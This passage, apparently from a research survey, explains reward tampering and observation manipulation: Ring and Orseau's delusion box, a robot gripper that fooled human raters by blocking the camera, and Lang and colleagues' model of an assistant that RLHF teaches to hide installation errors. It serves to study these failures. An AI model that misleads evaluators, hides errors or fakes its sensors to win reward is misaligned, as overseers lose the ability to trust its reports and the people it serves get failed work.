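None of these studies isolates the effect of choosing observations, and there may be no published experiment that does. A version of CoinRun in which the learner sees only a small part of the screen at a time could do so. During training, a fixed program would move the character, sometimes to the coin and sometimes to the end of the level. The coin would be somewhere other than the end in 2% of levels. Each learner would predict how much reward each destination brings. A learner could connect the reward to the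 coin only if it was looking at the coin when the reward arrived.

One learner would choose where to look. A yoked partner with different starting weights would receive the same views, log of gaze movements and rewards. A third learner would receive views from random places. In the test, all three would see the same complete pictures of new levels and pick a destination, and a ready-made controller would move the character there. The passive Atari agents often played too badly for anyone to tell what goal they had learned. The controller would avoid that problem, so picking the end of the level over the coin would be good evidence of a wrong goal, and picking neither would count as a failure of capability.

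If choosers and their partners went to the coin equally often, and more often than learners with random views, then gaze would affect goals only through the data it produces, and training on a recording of that data would have the same effect. If choosers went to the coin more often than their partners, the experimenters would have to check whether the partners' codes contained the coin's position. A partner whose code lacked it would be missing a concept, while a partner that went to the end even though its code included the position would have learned a different goal from the same observations.

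The experiment should compare gaze trained to reduce uncertainty about the reward with gaze trained only to help earn the reward, because the two mechanisms are expected to have opposite effects. It would also need many pairs of learners, since networks with different starting weights can learn different goals even from identical data.

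## Reward errors when the agent controls the sensors

The CoinRun agents received a correct reward in training. Many robots don't, because a program or a person has to judge their success from sensor data. Suppose a robot earns a point whenever its camera shows a clean table. It can earn the point by clearing the table, or by pointing the camera at a clean patch and leaving the plates where they are. Changing the observation is often less work than changing the world. This problem is called reward misspecification, because the reward is wrong from the start.

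### Two paths to the same reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this problem with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's decisions and rewards. For the robot at the table, the diagram contains two paths:

action → table → picture → reward

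action → camera → picture → reward

An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from its actions to its reward. Such a path does not guarantee an incentive, because the reward may not depend on that thing in practice.

Designers can't simply forbid a robot from influencing its reward through its camera, because the robot has to look around to do its work. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the reward function's input as changing the relationship between the world and the agent's observations beyond the range the designers intended. Turning the camera to look for a mug would normally fall within that range, but taping a picture of a mug over the lens would not. They treat it as a separate case when an agent alters the program that computes its reward, or the feedback that trains that program.

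Everitt and colleagues describe a grid world in which an agent earns points for diamonds it sees in a goal area and loses points for rocks. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and at certain places it can attach pictures of diamonds to its view. It earns the most by filling all four squares with pictures and then walking to the goal area, without moving any diamonds. The researchers worked this out from the rules of the grid world and didn't train an agent.

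An agent that steers by the same camera image used to compute its reward has a reason to keep that image accurate, because it can't find its way with the lens covered. If the reward comes from a separate camera, the agent can cover that camera and still see where it is going. A separate camera is therefore a safeguard only if the agent has less control over it than over the camera it steers by.

### The delusion box

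In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered agents with complete control over what they observe. They defined a delusion box as any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they arrive. The agent writes a program, d, and receives d(o) instead of the real observation o. They asked which of four ideal agents with unlimited computing power would use the box.

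| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | The reward signal in its observations | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal seeker | The chance of observations that satisfy a goal | Yes, if faking them is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
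| Knowledge seeker | The number of hypotheses about the world it can rule out | No |

Suppose a reward seeker expects an average reward of r per step without the box. It will use the box, at the latest, once it assigns a probability above 1 / (2 − r) to the box's existence. This threshold is 67% if r is 0.5 and 91% if r is 0.9. The knowledge seeker avoids the box because the output of its own program contains no information about the outside world.

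These are informal arguments about agents that nobody could build. They also assume that the world always responds the same way to the same sequence of actions, so the knowledge seeker never encounters a screen with truly random output.

One reply, from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on what the agent's world model implies about the table instead of on the picture. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach but acknowledges that it requires an accurate model, adding that an agent with an inaccurate one has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Everitt and colleagues find that the approach removes the incentive to fake observations if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and if those beliefs represent progress on the task. An ontology mismatch would violate the second condition,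 because a robot whose world model doesn't distinguish clean plates from dirty ones has no belief about cleanliness to reward.

### A gripper in front of the camera

The best-known real case comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes joint work with DeepMind. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of an agent's behavior and picked the better one. The system learned a reward function that explained these choices, then used it to train the agent with reinforcement learning. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video.

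The robot could control what the evaluators saw by moving its own body, without moving the camera. It didn't need to intend to fool anyone, because evaluators preferred clips that looked like a grasp and training reinforced whatever produced such clips. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The evaluators' judgments became more accurate, but the reward still depended on what they could see.

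### Choosing among ten views

An agent can also exploit errors it did nothing to create, just by choosing where to look. Suppose a robot has failed to grasp a mug, and ten cameras are watching. Each has a 5% chance of falsely showing success, perhaps because of glare or an awkward angle. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one camera shows a false success is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

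A robot that can choose which view determines its reward can therefore find a false success about 40% of the time. This estimate assumes that errors in different views are independent, but one badly placed gripper could block several views at once.

| How the view is chosen | Chance that a failure looks like a success |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 5% |
| At random, after the attempt | 5% |
| By the agent, if the errors are independent | 40% |
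| By the agent, if all ten views are wrong together | 5% |
| By the agent, if no two views are ever wrong together | 50% |

A picture that appears to show success is also weaker evidence when the agent chose the camera. Suppose half of all attempts succeed and a real success looks like one from every angle. When a fixed camera shows an apparent success, the attempt really succeeded 95% of the time, but this falls to 71% when the agent picked the camera.

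A fixed view and a random view start out equally reliable, but training can make the fixed view less reliable. If some position of the gripper always makes a failed attempt look successful from the fixed camera, the robot can learn to use that position and earn a false reward every time. If the position works for only one camera in ten, and someone picks the camera at random after the attempt, the robot earns a false reward 10% of the time. If the camera were picked before the attempt, the robot could adjust its position to match.

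Control over gaze doesn't always create this problem. In Hassler and colleagues' experiment with photographs, the network could choose its glimpses but could not change the correct answer that determined its reward, so it earned no reward for choosing a misleading glimpse.

### The noisy screen

Some rewards depend on the agent's own experience, so there is no outside task to fake. The standard example is curiosity based on prediction error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with this reward alone in 54 environments. With one way of encoding the screen, the agents outscored random players in 75% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to reward players for finding new things, so seeking novelty also tends to raise the score.

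The researchers saw no agent get stuck on random events in these games, so they built a maze to test for the problem. An agent had to cross nine rooms to reach a goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents also rewarded for curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television that changed channels at random whenever the agent took a particular action. Learning slowed drastically, though with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

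The reward for changing the channel never runs out, as with the random screen in the room with the button and lamp. One version of the agent measured its errors in a code learned with an inverse dynamics model. Such a code can leave out a random dot that moves on its own, but this television changed when the agent acted. A new channel was therefore evidence of which action the agent had taken, so training favored a code that included it.

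Later work tries to pay the agent only for errors it can reduce. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, trained a network to predict both the next observation and how noisy it would be:

reward = squared error − predicted noise

They first tested their corrected reward on pairs of handwritten digits. The same picture of a 0 always followed a 0, and a random digit from 2 to 9 followed a 1. An ordinary prediction-error reward stayed much higher for the random pairs, while the corrected reward became about equal for both. Neither network chose which pairs it saw, so the misleading reward couldn't affect its data. In a grid world where agents could switch on random noise, the reward did affect where they went, and only the agents with the corrected reward explored much.

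*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) also subtracts the error that will remain after training, which a second network learns to estimate. In the paper's grid world, half the locations always showed the same pattern and the other half showed random ones. The table gives each model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
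| Visiting rarely seen places | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error minus the estimated remainder | 1.86 |

A model that guessed one half for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned essentially nothing useful about the predictable half, which it had soon stopped visiting. Rewarding improvement also did worse than moving at random, because improvement measured from a single observation is noisy. The random agent had an easy task, though, because random movement can reach every part of an open grid. The new method remains untested in complex environments.

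*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies watching the television as reward hacking and suggests rewarding the change in prediction error. If turning toward the screen raises the error from 0.1 to 1, the agent gains 0.9, then gains nothing while it keeps watching and loses 0.9 when it looks away. Other proposals return to learning progress. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) tries to measure this progress from changes in the network's parameters. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration around such screens an open problem.

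### The dark room

An agent that tries to avoid surprise seems to have the opposite problem. The free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things act to keep their surprise low in the long run. Active inference is its account of how they choose actions. Surprise here is −log₂ p, the same measure that prediction-error curiosity rewards.

A dark, silent room is very predictable, so it seems that an agent that seeks predictable observations should find one and stay there. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does something similar by feeding itself a predictable sequence.

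Most defenders reply that surprise depends on the agent's model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, evolution and experience give an animal prior beliefs about the states it will normally be in, such as being fed and hydrated. If a person's model assigns a 50% probability to spending an hour in a lit kitchen and 1% to spending it in a dark cell, the kitchen carries 1 bit of surprise and the cell 6.6 bits. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to spend a long time in the dark. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives a similar answer to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who revived the objection.

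Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue in *Controlled Optimism* that some predictions about the body are innate and carry great weight, while others gain weight through habit or social learning. Sun and Firestone summarize this reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* with the example of a hungry agent that had predicted a full belly and can reduce the error by eating.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, focus instead on the error an agent expects in the long term. An agent that minimizes this error has a reason to explore now, because what it learns will make later observations less surprising. This explains why such an agent would leave the room to learn something useful, but it explains less well why people dance or give to charity, which critics cite as behavior that doesn't obviously reduce error even in the long run.

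*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that prefers the events that are most certain under its world model. Under the usual rule for choosing actions, the agent would stay where it expected to learn least. FEPS avoids this by adjusting a parameter so that the agent picks actions likely to improve its model.

The replies to the dark room problem show that a surprise minimizer need not prefer the dark, but they use prior beliefs for much of what a reward function does elsewhere. A robot that expects to see a clean table could satisfy that expectation by cleaning the table or by looking at a clean patch. An animal can't so easily fake the signals it uses to detect whether it has eaten. This is an inference from the theory, and the replies don't test it.

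### People who see only part of what happened

Language models often do work that the person rating it can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards in such cases. In the paper's model, an evaluator sees an observation, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers behavior with the higher expected value under that belief. Training therefore favors the behavior that looks best to the evaluator.

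Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failed one −5, and doing nothing 0. Half of all attempts fail, and hiding errors lowers the value of an attempt by 1, whether or not it succeeds. An evaluator who sees neither a success message nor an error thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did nothing. The evaluator believes every success message.

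| Behavior | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−5) = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hide errors | ½ × 9 + ½ × (−6) = 1.5 | ½ × 10 + ½ × (0.1 × −6) = 4.7 |

Training on this evaluator's feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors. If the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure at 90%, hiding errors would look worth only 2.3, and training would favor showing them. When Lang and colleagues simulated the example, the assistant switched behavior exactly where their calculation predicted.

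Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy looks better than another to the evaluator partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, a student might spend a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week's. "When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if one policy looks best but isn't, and the policy that is best doesn't look best, then the first policy has at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

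The obvious remedy is to account for what the evaluator could see. This produced the best policy in three of four test settings, though the researchers attribute one of those three results to luck. Sometimes even unlimited feedback leaves several reward functions possible, because the evaluator can't tell apart the events on which they differ. A system that could report what it knows would help, but building one raises the problem of the diamond in the vault. Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which language models learned to mislead people who had limited time or information.

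### Hiding information from someone with the same goals

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that an assistant can hide information from a person without having a bad goal. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person more information.

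Suppose a person wants to install a program and sees a list of five available versions, two of which will work on their computer. The assistant knows which two, but it can only remove versions from the list. If it removes nothing, the person picks at random and succeeds 40% of the time. If it removes the three that won't work, the person always succeeds. Each removal by itself takes away information, since the removed version was available. But someone who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one.

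Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason to interfere disappears if the assistant has no private information or can freely tell the person what it knows. They expect the reason to remain common in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

People's mistakes can be another reason to interfere. Suppose a person must choose between two settings. One is worthless, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so that its expected value is 4. In a common model of human error, people choose the better of two options more reliably when the difference is large:

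P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference))

With the summary, the person earns an average of 4 × 0.982 = 3.93. With the manual, the average is ½ × (1 × 0.731 + 7 × 0.999) = 3.86. The assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual, although a person who made no mistakes would do equally well with either.

The assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. In one example, it makes two similar computers look different so that the person's choice between them reveals a preference it can use later. If the person can communicate the preference, the assistant doesn't need to do this.

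Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding products gave the person some information about the products' quality but destroyed other information. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide products. Interference can still be harmful, because an assistant with a different goal might hide the same things. We therefore can't tell which goal an assistant has just from the fact that it hides information.

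### What changes for a passive learner

A model that learns to predict recorded text can't change the text, so it can lower its error only by predicting better. By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, it has no incentive to influence its observations. Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker has a similar objective, and it uses the delusion box only because its actions affect what it will have to predict.

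The argument fails if predictions affect the data. For example, if a traffic model trains on the routes drivers took after seeing its forecasts, those forecasts can affect its future error, although this alone doesn't prove that the model has an incentive to influence the data.

A passive learner can learn to exploit a reward error if its records include rewards. Suppose a robot's records include an episode in which the camera slipped toward a clean patch of table and the robot got its point. A passive learner can learn from this episode that the movement earns reward. It can't change any reward while it trains on the records, but it may repeat the movement once it can act. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to apply in some form to agents that collect data and learn in separate phases, but they leave the details to later work. An active learner can also discover movements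 that no recording contains, and its training will reinforce any that earn reward.

Current language models go through both stages. Pretraining on recorded text does not reward them for influencing what people see, but later training on people's ratings can. A model may learn to mislead people even if it does not produce the rated answers itself. Lang and colleagues show that their analysis also covers direct preference optimization, which can train a model on recorded comparisons between answers. If the people who made those comparisons saw only part of what happened, a passive learner could acquire the same misleading behavior from their choices.
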